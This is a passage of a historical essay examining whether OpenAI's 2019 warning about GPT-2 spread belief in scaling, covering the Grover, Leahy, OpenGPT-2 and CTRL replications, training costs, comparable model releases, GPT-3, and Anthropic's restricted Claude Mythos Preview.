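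The 17 per cent figure understates belief in scale, because someone could doubt that size alone would solve every important problem and still expect large gains from every future increase in size. Far more respondents, some 57 per cent, agreed with the milder statement that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence, though that is a judgment about progress so far, not a forecast. Respondents could also dislike the field's priorities without doubting scale, and nearly three quarters of them worked in universities, which can seldom afford to train the largest models. The sample also leaned towards the United States and Twitter users.

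Language researchers guessed that almost half of their colleagues held the strong view of scale, but only about a sixth did. Michael and colleagues suspected that public discussion of large models did not reflect what the community thought. Prominent announcements can make an opinion seem more common than it is, and OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was one of the most prominent. By 2022, however, researchers had also seen GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, a far larger model announced just before the survey, and the survey cannot show how much each model influenced their guesses.

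Isolating GPT-2's effect would have required asking the same people the same question about scale shortly before and shortly after February 2019, then asking those who changed their minds whether the samples, the scores or the warning had persuaded them. The 2019 survey came too late and covered a different topic. The 2022 survey included a suitable question, but it came after three years of other models. Its results still put a rough limit on GPT-2's influence, since most language specialists did not accept the strongest form of the belief in scale by mid-2022, whatever effect GPT-2 and its warning had elsewhere.

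OpenAI released ChatGPT about five months after that survey closed. Many more researchers have since come to expect larger models to be more capable, though developers now also get large gains from other kinds of training.

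## Copying: who rebuilt GPT-2 and why

In 2019, training a language model as large as the full GPT-2 took a week or more of expensive computing, and newcomers also needed months of preparation. Anyone who did it had presumably decided that a model of that size was worth the trouble. Four groups outside OpenAI did so publicly between May and September 2019, and their papers, blog posts and later interviews give some idea of why. All four used TPUs, chips that Google designs for training neural networks and rents out by the hour.

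### Grover

The earliest of the four copies came from people who wanted to know what a propagandist could do with such a model. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) presented Grover, a program that writes fake news articles, in late May. The team, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, trained GPT-2's design at three of OpenAI's four sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, on 120 gigabytes of news. Grover was trained on each article together with its headline, author, date and website, so an operator could type in a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", name a newspaper, and get an article in that paper's style.

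The researchers meant Grover as a defence. Paid readers rated propaganda from real websites 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and 2.42 after Grover had rewritten it. But an adapted version of Grover was also the best detector of Grover's articles, recognising them 92 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the best alternative. The researchers concluded that keeping such models secret would deprive defenders of their best tool. Even so, they published only the smaller generators at first, along with the training code and detectors of every size, and sent the largest generator to researchers who asked for it by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that an immediate public release might "rub people the wrong way".

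A footnote in the paper thanks OpenAI's staged release policy, among other work, for "drawing attention to neural disinformation". This is close to Bostrom's attention hazard, except that the people whose attention OpenAI had caught were trying to prevent harm from misuse. They seem to have chosen 1.5 billion parameters because that was the size of the model OpenAI had described as a threat.

Their experiments nevertheless produced new evidence about size. A Grover detector was less than 81 per cent accurate on articles from a larger Grover, but more than 98 per cent accurate when it was the larger of the two. Zellers and colleagues called size "highly important" in this arms race between generators and detectors, and expected that more money and engineering time could yield stronger generators. They also found that training text mattered a great deal. On news articles, Grover's perplexity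 was more than five points lower than that of same-sized GPT-2 models.

Some of this work would probably have happened without OpenAI's warning. The same researchers had already studied how well GPT and BERT could tell machine-written sentences from human ones, so a much better text generator would have interested them anyway. The warning more plausibly explains why they built a fake-news generator and why they worked so fast, starting in April and finishing by the end of May.

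### A student in Munich

The next person to copy GPT-2 was Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who worked without a laboratory. On 6 June, his blog post *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) announced that he had rebuilt the full model and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody showed him a convincing reason not to. He had taught himself machine learning in his spare time and had never used a TPU or a Transformer before. The project took him about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and cost him 600 to 800 euros of his own money. The final run lasted about a week on a "pod" of 512 linked TPU cores, which Google lent him for free. In the meantime he released the largest GPT-2 that anyone could download, a model slightly larger than OpenAI's 355-million-parameter version.

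Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into "a myth", something magical and scary. He thought this would discourage established researchers from copying it, but he saw himself as a hacker, to whom a forbidden thing was more enticing. "It was much cooler to do something scary, you know?" he said. He also assumed that OpenAI, which he had once admired, was hoarding information out of greed. None of these reasons concerns GPT-2's scores. He gave this account afterwards, but it fits what he did in 2019, when he tried to rebuild the very model OpenAI had withheld.

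Leahy learned from Clark about real propaganda campaigns, such as Russia's on social media during the annexation of Crimea, but was still inclined to publish after their call. He changed his mind after a second call, with a researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that works on how to make superintelligent AI safe. Leahy had been drawn to GPT-2 because it seemed dangerous, but the researcher thought that releasing it would do little direct harm. The researcher thought the important question was whether AI laboratories could get used to being cautious before they built far more powerful systems. Leahy agreed at once, and did not want to become famous as the first person to break the new norm. On 13 June he announced that he would not release the model.

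The copy was also not very good. In *Addendum*, which he posted the same day, Leahy admitted that he had let training text leak into his tests and had published samples from a half-trained version. OpenAI helped him measure the model properly. Its perplexity on LAMBADA was 109, while GPT-2's was 8.6. On WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 44, while GPT-2's was 19. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in February.

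Leahy's model was poor even though it had the right number of parameters and he had at least as much hardware as OpenAI. He blamed quirks in his training setup, which he thought were easy to fix. Zellers told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data and probably some poor settings. Size was evidently not enough, and an outsider who knew only OpenAI's paper could miss what else was needed. But the announcement had spread much further than a correction was likely to. It had drawn responses from cryptocurrency enthusiasts and a Spanish website about motherhood, and Zellers had shared it as a sign that even an undergraduate could reproduce GPT-2.

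Of the four copies, Leahy's most clearly depended on OpenAI's warning. If OpenAI had withheld the weights without explanation, there would have been much less mystique, and if it had published them, there would have been nothing to rebuild. But Leahy said his other main reason was the free computing, and he had more or less given up before Google offered him the pod.

### Two students at Brown

On 22 August, just after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter model, two master's students at Brown University put a full-sized copy of GPT-2 online. *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, explained that OpenAI had not released its largest model and that they wanted other people to be able to build on one. They argued that OpenAI's policy relied on such models being hard to reproduce, and that two students with no experience of language modelling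 had just shown otherwise. They also borrowed the Grover team's argument that large models are the best defence against text from large models.

They borrowed Grover's code as well. They changed it to train on ordinary web pages and kept nearly all its settings, which spared them the guesswork that had caused Leahy's attempt to fail. To rebuild the training data they followed links from Reddit, as OpenAI had, but the GPT-2 paper gave few details of how OpenAI had cleaned the text, and OpenAI's researchers did not answer the students' questions. Even so, on most tests the copy did only slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter model. Six months after the announcement, anyone could for the first time download a model roughly as good as the full GPT-2.

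OpenGPT-2 was a response to OpenAI's withholding of the GPT-2 weights, and it would have had no purpose if OpenAI had published them in February. If OpenAI had instead kept them for commercial reasons and said nothing about misuse, the students might still have wanted an open copy, but they would have had no security policy to test. Much of their post is about that policy. The post does not discuss what a model larger than GPT-2 might do.

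### Salesforce's CTRL

In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, with 1.63 billion parameters. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) called it "the largest publicly released language model to date". That was true of total parameters, but about 320 million of them were in the table for CTRL's unusually large vocabulary of about 250,000 words and word fragments. Excluding such tables, as Kaplan and colleagues later did when counting parameters, CTRL had about 1.32 billion, slightly fewer than GPT-2's 1.47 billion.

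Keskar and colleagues wanted a model that people could steer. They labelled every training text with a code for its source or subject, so that the code for reviews, together with a rating of 1.0, would produce a complaint about a product. Web addresses also worked as codes. When they invented a CNN address about an American president meeting a British prime minister, CTRL wrote about Bush and Blair if the address contained the year 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. (The 2007 address was dated September, when Blair had been out of office for nearly three months.)

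The CTRL paper names three inspirations: the control available in image generation, recent progress in text generation, for which it cites the GPT-2 paper, and work on getting one program to do many language tasks. The team cited GPT-2 in response to the model, not the warning. Some of them had done the 2018 work on many tasks, so CTRL also continued their own research and would most likely have existed without any warning.

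The warning did affect how they presented it. In the paper's ethics section, Keskar and colleagues say that history shows scientists' self-imposed moratoriums are inadequate, and that they had instead asked experts at the Partnership on AI to review the release. They had also spent time imagining malicious uses. Salesforce added that outside members of its ethics council had given advice. The company then published everything, with a code of conduct that Keskar and colleagues admit "has no legal force".

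In *Pretrained AI Models* (2019), Varshney, Keskar and Socher, three of CTRL's five authors, argued that OpenAI's limited self-regulation might even encourage others, because "knowing that something can be done is often a greater spur" than a detailed description of the method. This is Bostrom's idea hazard, in which the demonstration itself is the spur. The three presented it as a general lesson about science, but they published CTRL within weeks of writing the paper, so it may also describe their own experience.

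None of the four copies was much larger than GPT-2. Anyone acting on the belief that a much larger model would bring another large gain should have tried to build one, and these groups did not, partly because of their hardware. Leahy could not fit a 1.5-billion-parameter model into his TPUs' memory with Adam, the usual training method, so he used one that needed less memory. Keskar and colleagues also chose a method that saved memory, and trained on shorter passages than OpenAI had. To train a much larger model, developers had to split it across many processors, as Nvidia did that summer with a model of 8.3 billion parameters.

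### Google's free computing power

The copying is weaker evidence of belief in scale because the copiers did not pay for their computing power. Leahy and the Brown students got it from the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a Google programme that lends TPUs to researchers. Leahy started with a few small TPUs, but they could not hold the model. When Google's staff asked what he thought of the hardware, he mentioned GPT-2 and said he would need a whole pod. They offered him one by email, and he told Shevlane that he almost fell off his chair when he read it during a lecture.

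He guessed that someone at Google found the whole thing funny. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two Brown students, had a more commercial explanation. Developers have to adapt the code for a large model to one type of chip, so anyone who builds on that code tends to rent the same chips. For a while it was much easier to train a model of GPT-2's size on TPUs than on Nvidia's processors, and Google wanted published papers that showed this. GPT-2, he said, "was really good marketing for their TPUs". This is a student's view of a company's motives, but it fits what the company did. Grover's makers thanked Google for credits and technical help. Keskar and colleagues thanked the same team for help with hardware and code, though they did not say whether they had paid for it.

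Google rents out computers, so it gains from belief in scale and would have wanted large models on its chips even without OpenAI's warning. But the warning made promoting them more awkward. According to Gokaslan, after the fuss over Leahy, Google asked the Brown students to release their model quietly because it did not want newspapers to report that it was handing out the means to build dangerous programs. The warning also did much to make GPT-2 famous, which was one reason the model was good marketing.

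### What a copy cost

Estimates of the cost of training a model like GPT-2 range from under 10,000 dollars to half a million.

| Model | Estimate in dollars | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Grover, largest size | 25,000 | One run |
| Leahy's model | 43,000 | Computing for the whole project |
| OpenGPT-2 | 50,000 | One run |
| OpenGPT-2 | 500,000 | Ten runs, most of them wasted |
| OpenGPT-2 | Under 10,000 | One slow run, if done again |
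| GPT-2, according to Shevlane | 25,000 to 50,000 | One run |
| GPT-2, according to Varshney and colleagues | 250,000 | Training, without the search for good settings |

Zellers and colleagues showed their working. They used 256 TPU cores for two weeks at 30 cents per core per hour:

256 × 24 × 14 × 0.30 ≈ 25,800 dollars

Collecting the news articles cost another 10,000 dollars. Leahy's final run, with 512 cores for about a week, used roughly the same amount of computing, so his higher figure must reflect a higher hourly price or his earlier experiments. The Brown students' two larger figures differ because the students trained ten models to test different data and settings, and the first was the best. They put the 500,000 dollars in their post, then removed it after a reader asked whether "you can too" applied only to people with that much to spare. Gokaslan thought one run of more than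 a month on slower machines could do it for under 10,000 dollars.

Varshney and colleagues' estimate that GPT-2 cost 250,000 dollars to train is harder to explain. They gave no method, and their figure excludes the search for a good design and settings, so failed attempts cannot account for it. At the price Zellers and colleagues paid, 250,000 dollars would rent the 256 cores used for Grover for about nineteen weeks. Keskar and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 250,000-dollar estimate, trained CTRL on 256 cores in about two weeks. Unless OpenAI trained GPT-2 for far longer than its copiers trained their models, the estimate is probably too high.

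A realistic price was therefore somewhere around 25,000 to 50,000 dollars, too much for most students but a minor expense for a technology company. A company could spend that out of curiosity, so even those that paid were risking little on scale. Because many companies and universities could afford it, OpenAI's policy could last only as long as they chose to cooperate.

### Groups that waited for OpenAI

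Several groups cooperated with OpenAI's staged release. Hugging Face, then a small company working on chatbots, said in May that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, built a text generator called HAIM and in July published only a 345-million-parameter version, to match the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. Researchers from Facebook and Harvard trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model for a study of how to detect machine-written text, but did not publish the model.

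Fear of the model had little to do with these companies' decisions to limit their releases. An employee of Hugging Face told Shevlane that it would have been unfair to OpenAI to release a large model after borrowing so much from GPT-2, and that the company expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway. AI21 wrote that people were overemphasising the risk of fake news, but that it was following OpenAI out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue.

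Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, cited Hugging Face, AI21, Grover and Leahy as signs that OpenAI was already influencing others. She is a law professor who had commented on a draft of OpenAI's announcement, so she was not a detached observer. By the time her article appeared in October, the Grover team had released its largest model after all, reasoning that other large models were now public and one more would do little harm. The restraint had lasted about six months before OpenGPT-2 came out in August, followed by CTRL in September, and each release made the next easier to justify. In November, OpenAI used much the same argument for releasing the full GPT-2.

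Companies that held back their weights had already seen what their own large models could do, so the delay made little difference to what they knew about such models.

Some copies were never made public. In August, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That number may include Leahy and the Grover team, but there could well have been more groups, since OpenAI said it was often unclear whom to approach at other organisations. The published copies are limited evidence of why people rebuilt GPT-2, because someone who publishes a copy of a withheld model usually has an opinion about withholding and writes about that. A company that trained a copy privately for its own products would have cared much more about how well it worked. Such a company might be a better example of a group convinced by GPT-2's results, but nobody has recorded what the private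 groups were thinking.

### From Leahy to EleutherAI

Of the four public copies, only Leahy's has a visible connection to much larger models. In July 2020, he and others founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met online. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) reports that the group set out to replicate GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter successor to GPT-2 that OpenAI had announced that spring. The group went on to publish GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, the last of which has 20 billion parameters.

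The members' own accounts leave little doubt that GPT-3 prompted this. EleutherAI's light-hearted history of its first year begins after the unveiling of GPT-3 in 2020, when "the entire ML [machine learning] world is unimpressed" and a few nerds are holding out against the "scaling-deniers". It describes the founders as people who believed in scale when others did not, which none of the copiers of 2019 had said of themselves. The founders also had a more ambitious target. VentureBeat, which spoke to Leahy, reported that the group hoped for performance similar to GPT-3's from a model of roughly the same size. Leahy, who a year earlier had held back a weak copy of GPT-2 to support a norm of caution, was now helping to build a public version of a model more than a hundred times larger.

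His GPT-2 project had taught him how to train a large model and had put him in touch with the people at Google who lent out TPUs. Access to hardware may again have mattered as much as the mystique. In a later retrospective, EleutherAI said it had started as a chat server set up by "some TPU enthusiasts", and it again relied on someone else's processors to train GPT-NeoX-20B. By then its members had evidence of their own, as EleutherAI recalled that the model's loss kept falling and its test results kept rising until they ended the training.

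If OpenAI had never warned anyone about GPT-2, EleutherAI might not have had a founder who had already practised on a large model. It would probably still have existed in some form, because GPT-3 would still have come out and other members wanted to copy it.

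## Comparison: models announced with and without a warning

OpenAI released GPT-3, which EleutherAI's founders set out to copy, in 2020 without the kind of warning it had attached to GPT-2. Most other large language models of the period also came out without one, and their reception helps show how much of the attention GPT-2 received was due to its warning.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in 2026, is the opposite case, because its warning was at least as prominent as OpenAI's.

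| Model | Announced | Parameters | What outsiders got | Public warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (OpenAI) | June 2018 | 117 million | Code and weights | None |
| BERT (Google) | October 2018 | 110 and 340 million | Code and weights | None |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | The smallest version, then the rest over nine months | Prominent |
| Megatron-LM (Nvidia) | August 2019 | 8.3 billion | Training code | None |
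| T5 (Google) | October 2019 | Up to 11 billion | Code, weights and training text | None |
| Meena (Google) | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | No model | A remark about safety |
| Turing-NLG (Microsoft) | February 2020 | 17 billion | A demonstration for a few academics | None |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | A paper, then use through OpenAI's servers | A discussion inside the paper |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | Not disclosed | Use by about 50 partners | Prominent |

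Citations and downloads are a poor way to compare these models. Nobody could download the withheld models, and a 2018 paper keeps gaining citations because of later work. What other developers built with a model is a better sign of what they thought of it at the time.

### Models that researchers adopted without alarm

OpenAI released GPT-1's weights without a warning, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. But GPT-1 also couldn't write a convincing page, so the lack of attention could be due to either the missing warning or the weak writing.

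BERT is more informative about researchers. It learns by filling in missing words rather than continuing a text, so Google had nothing like GPT-2's unicorn story to show newspapers. Researchers adopted it anyway, though nobody had told them it was dangerous. When Nvidia described the state of the field in August 2019, BERT and related models such as XLNet and RoBERTa had already matched or passed human scores on popular tests of language understanding. Nvidia also announced that it could train the larger version of BERT in a record 47 minutes, which suggests that many people wanted to train it.

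Four months before OpenAI's warning, BERT also gave specialists some public evidence that larger models perform better. Google had released two versions, and Nvidia pointed out that the larger one, with about three times the parameters, scored 3 per cent better on average on GLUE, a collection of language tests. The gain was modest, but anyone with a suitable computer could download both versions and check it.

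Nvidia's researchers found that BERT's results got worse as they made it larger. *Megatron-LM* (2019) describes rearranging two parts of each layer: the step that keeps the numbers passing through the network in a steady range, and the shortcut that carries a layer's input around it. After this small change, results improved with every increase in size. A researcher who had simply enlarged BERT might have wrongly concluded that making the model larger no longer helped.

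Google's T5 was about seven times the size of the full GPT-2, and Google published its weights roughly two weeks before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. T5 treats every task as turning one text into another, such as a question into an answer. Researchers used it widely, and it caused no public alarm. As with BERT, though, Google did not present it as a tool for writing stories or news, so its quiet reception is better evidence of how specialists reacted than of how the public would have.

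### Larger than GPT-2 and withheld quietly

Nvidia announced its 8.3-billion-parameter model while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. Microsoft followed with Turing-NLG on 10 February 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020). Neither company released the weights or gave a reason for withholding them. This makes the two models the most useful for comparison, because OpenAI had explained its secrecy with a public warning.

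At the end of *MegatronLM*, a technical post, Nvidia said it would "open source our work" so that others could reproduce and extend it. Nvidia was referring to the code, but a reader could easily have missed that it had withheld anything. Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* offered a private demonstration to a small group of academics for testing and feedback, and did not mention misuse.

Cameron, the senior OpenAI interviewee, believed that the argument over GPT-2 led to both decisions. He said that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity and that Microsoft was worried about the risks of machine-written text. Cameron worked for a rival and had an incentive to think OpenAI's policy was influential, but he was in contact with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. If he was right, OpenAI's warning affected what these companies released but not what they told the public.

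Google's Meena, a chatbot trained on social media conversations, falls in between. Google's researchers said they were working on safety and bias and, given the difficulties, were not yet offering a public demonstration. They were still weighing the risks and benefits of releasing the weights. Microsoft was less consistent with its own chatbot, DialoGPT. Its researchers published the model but left out a small piece of code needed to produce replies, and one of them then linked to replacements that other people had written.

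The press treated the two larger models as records. VentureBeat's *Nvidia trains world's largest Transformer-based language model* reported that Nvidia's model was 24 times larger than BERT and five times larger than GPT-2. ITPro, in *Microsoft unveils 'largest ever' AI natural language model*, and BigDATAwire both put Turing-NLG's size in their headlines. These outlets write for people who work with computers. Although both models were much larger than GPT-2, neither their size nor the withholding of the weights drew general news coverage like that of February 2019.

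The warning, then, drew more attention, but coverage of the models announced without one better conveyed the belief in scale. VentureBeat and BigDATAwire both gave the number of parameters, which none of the twelve reports on GPT-2 had done. *Bigger is Better*, an item in the AI newsletter The Batch, compared the field to an arms race in parameters and described the key insight of Turing-NLG as more parameters, more training data and more computing power. Trade publications were always more likely than newspapers to print such figures, but reporters also focused on a model's size when companies gave them no danger to write about.

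Microsoft had not warned that Turing-NLG was dangerous, but Fudzilla's *Microsoft’s Turing-NLG AI is so scary* (2020) did. It told readers that Microsoft would not let the model out of the lab, and joked that Clippy, the old Microsoft Office assistant, would start searching for Sarah Connor, the heroine of the *Terminator* films. A year after GPT-2, withholding a language model was apparently enough for a writer to suggest that it was dangerous. The article also listed the parameter counts of BERT, GPT-2, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, so readers got evidence about size along with the alarm.

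### Nvidia's reasons for building a larger model

Nvidia makes GPUs, the processors most developers use to train neural networks, so it earns money when people build larger models. Its head of research has described the part of the research arm that includes AI research as trying to create demand for Nvidia's products by developing software that needs GPUs to run well.

Memory limited Nvidia to training models of at most about 1.2 billion parameters on one GPU of the time. Its Megatron project got around this limit by splitting the large tables of numbers in each layer across eight GPUs. The eight GPUs combined their partial results twice per layer while making a prediction and twice more while correcting the parameters. Nvidia ran 64 of these groups at once, each on different text, so training the full model took 512 GPUs.

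Nvidia then released the code for free, and in a 2020 presentation it listed a "low barrier to entry" first among its goals for Megatron. Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who had copied GPT-2, thought that a high school student with enough money could now train such a model. Robin, from OpenAI's policy team, pointed out that a chip maker wants to make training easy but has less reason to release the weights. Running a downloaded model takes far fewer GPUs than training one from scratch.

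Nvidia would have promoted large models anyway, so its enthusiasm is weak evidence that GPT-2 changed the company's mind. The reasons it gave are more useful. Nvidia wrote that GPT-2 had shown how "scaling to larger generative sizes" with more text produced models that could write coherently, and it expected language models to keep growing. Neither of its posts mentions OpenAI's warning, which fits the view that the model rather than the warning persuaded Nvidia, but a company promoting large models was unlikely to repeat a warning about them.

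Nvidia's first results were weaker evidence for the benefits of size than its announcement suggested. It trained the 8.3-billion-parameter model on 37 gigabytes of web text, about as much as OpenAI had used, and got a perplexity of 17.41 on WikiText-103. GPT-2 had scored 17.48 with less than a fifth of the parameters. Nvidia's model also began to overfit after about six passes through the data. In September Nvidia reported that a new run on 174 gigabytes had lowered the perplexity to 10.81. The extra parameters made a large difference only with more training data, as the scaling laws that OpenAI published a few months later would predict.

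The new run also included smaller models trained on the same text, and results kept improving with size beyond GPT-2. A 2.5-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 12.68 on WikiText-103 and got 61.5 per cent of LAMBADA's missing words right, compared with 10.81 and 66.5 per cent for the largest model. By September 2019, Nvidia had thus published evidence that the next increase in size would help. This evidence supported the forecasting half of belief in scale better than anything in OpenAI's announcement did, but it came without a warning and received no general news coverage.

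Other developers did notice Megatron. Microsoft used Nvidia's code to train Turing-NLG, and added its own software to cut the number of GPUs needed from 1,024 to 256. According to Nvidia's presentation, Megatron also inspired Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot. Microsoft said it was following an existing trend of larger models performing better, and cited BERT and GPT-2 together as examples of what large models had achieved. Nvidia had also paired the two in its technical post. Both companies gave BERT, which was released without a warning, as much credit as GPT-2. We would expect GPT-2 to stand out in their accounts if its warning had convinced them of the value of scale.

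Microsoft also had a commercial reason to want larger models. It found that a larger model needed fewer worked examples to learn a new task, and those examples are expensive because people have to write them by hand. One large model could therefore serve many products, including Bing and Office. A company could calculate this saving without knowing about GPT-2's unicorn story or the warning about fake news.

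### GPT-3 before and after people could use it

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper at the end of May 2020. The paper discussed possible misuse, but OpenAI did not make the danger the focus of its announcement. The Next Web's headline about the model mentioned sad poems and bad grammar. EleutherAI's members later remembered the machine-learning world as unimpressed.

In June OpenAI began letting selected testers use GPT-3 through an API, which lets other people's software send text to the model and receive its continuation. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places this method about halfway between full secrecy and full openness, because outsiders can study what the model does while the developer keeps the weights and can watch for misuse. In July testers posted what they had made, including programs that turned a plain description of a web page into its code. On 19 July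 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much". The following March, OpenAI said more than 300 applications were using the model.

This sequence is the closest thing to an experiment in this comparison. Between May and July, GPT-3 still had 175 billion parameters, the evidence in the paper didn't change, and OpenAI issued no new warning. The main change was that people outside the company could use the model and show others the results. Rival companies were also paying attention. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, another item from The Batch, recalls that the world greeted GPT-3 and its successors with "unprecedented enthusiasm".

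The evidence has some weaknesses. Testers chose their best results, just as OpenAI had chosen the unicorn story. Access was also scarce, which may have made the model more intriguing to people who could not get it, as happened to Leahy with GPT-2. And people could be enthusiastic about a program that writes code without having a view about why it can. But OpenAI had made GPT-3's size central to its account of the model, and anybody who had tried the public versions of GPT-2 could compare them with a model more than a hundred times larger.

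Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release before moving to Hugging Face, tracked model releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that restricted access became more common after GPT-2's release in 2019. Models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while large companies usually kept more powerful ones closed. This doesn't establish that GPT-2's release caused the change, since a company that plans to sell a model has a good reason to withhold it whether or not it is dangerous. As withholding weights became routine, it stopped being news, so a developer that wanted the public to notice would have to explain why it was withholding something.

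### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was its most capable model and that the public would not be able to use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, attributes the decision largely to Mythos's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, including some unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could look for such flaws and fix them. According to a footnote in the report, Anthropic's own safety policy did not require the restriction.

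Journalists immediately compared Claude Mythos to GPT-2. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* described Mythos as the first system since 2019 that a major developer had judged too dangerous for the public. According to the system card, Anthropic decided not to make the model "generally available" because of a large increase in capabilities. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* linked the two models through Jack Clark, who had run OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and was now leading a new research unit at Anthropic. It also quoted Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, who had said in 2019 that staged release was not very useful for a model so easy to copy but might set a precedent.

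The warning drew attention. Within about a week, German banks were consulting the authorities about the risks, and the Bank of England said testing of AI risks had intensified. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that the announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else". Many of his colleagues thought the model was about what they had expected.

Marcus went further in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He noted that Clark and Dario and Daniela Amodei had all signed the GPT-2 announcement, and accused them of using the same strategy for seven years: "Scare, hype, release." Anthropic's valuation had risen after the warning, and two months later the company put a version of the model on sale. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expressed sympathy for people who saw such statements as scare-mongering for marketing. Anthropic could have signed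 up its partners discreetly and left outside testers to publish their findings. But the publicity also alerted thousands of organisations outside the programme that they needed to fix their software faster.

Anthropic defended the restriction as a precaution that set it back commercially. According to Ana Maria Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Dario Amodei said in October that Anthropic had had models of this class in February but kept them from general release until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. He said the company had probably given up much of a lead of several months. As a chief executive answering critics, Amodei had an interest in defending the decision, but a company does normally lose sales by keeping its best model off the market. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, also lent the warning some support by reporting that the partners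 had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

In the same document, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. But it released the guarded version, Fable, no more than nine days later. However, the safeguards were strict enough to annoy customers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company had been quietly downgrading some requests and had agreed to tell users when it did so.

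Outside tests supported the claim of danger better than any evidence available in February 2019. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on hacking exercises and a simulated company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a step up from earlier models, in a field where progress was already fast. Mythos solved 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises, a level no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete the network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the network had no active defenders. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the result to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, and AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected network.

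Critics who thought the danger was real could still object that Anthropic had exaggerated how new it was. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, pointed out that Anthropic had reported more than 500 previously unknown flaws found by an earlier model, and that outsiders could not easily measure the improvement while Mythos stayed private. Later AISI tests partly supported both sides. Mythos had beaten AISI's estimate of the trend, but so had OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, considered the security risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off. The evidence makes it hard to maintain that Anthropic invented the threat, but it doesn't settle how much the company also wanted the publicity.

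Mythos shows that a warning can still attract enormous attention when people are used to powerful language models, but it is much weaker evidence that warnings spread belief in scale. The Decoder's comparison gives a parameter count for GPT-2 but not for Mythos, and the public argument was about hacking. Most developers had also been building for years on the assumption that scale worked, so few people in the field were left to convince.

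### What else differed

No two of these models differed only in whether they came with a warning. The quality of the published samples may explain the lack of headlines about Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG just as well as the lack of a warning does. OpenAI gave reporters samples about talking unicorns and stolen nuclear material. Nvidia's announcement had charts of perplexity and processor speed. Microsoft published an introduction written by Turing-NLG, but the examples that followed included a summary of a Microsoft blog post about carbon emissions, which gave newspapers little to work with. If Microsoft had published a page of good fiction, Turing-NLG might have become famous even if nobody had mentioned danger.

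OpenAI's fame is harder to assess. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were much larger companies, so OpenAI was not better known in general. But it was associated with Elon Musk, whom most of the GPT-2 reports mentioned, and its stated aim of building machines with human-level abilities made it easier to present an ordinary research result as a step towards something extraordinary. Some of the people who asked for access to GPT-3 in 2020 would have known of OpenAI only because of the warning about GPT-2, so GPT-3's success was not wholly independent of that warning.

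GPT-2 also had the advantage of coming first. Fluent machine-written prose was new in February 2019 and much less so by August, when Nvidia announced a model that wrote broadly similar prose. The second model of its kind usually gets less coverage, however large it is. Every model in the comparison that matched or exceeded GPT-2 at writing also came after the warning, and their makers all knew about it.

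The last difference is whether people could try the model. Anyone could use the released versions of GPT-2 on Adam King's website, and GPT-3's testers could share their results within minutes. Almost nobody outside Nvidia and Microsoft could use those companies' largest models. Direct use could therefore explain much of why GPT-3 and Turing-NLG were received differently, though GPT-3 was also about ten times larger. It cannot explain the first wave of stories about GPT-2, because the public then had only the smallest version.

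## Testimony: what convinced those who built and paid for larger models

A few people could use the largest models long before the public could, and they included many of those who went on to build or pay for bigger ones. GPT-3 needed thousands of processors, and only a handful of executives and laboratory heads could assign that many to one project. Their views on scale therefore had more effect on what happened next than those of the wider research community. Several have since explained their thinking in interviews or in court, and some of their emails from 2019 are now public.

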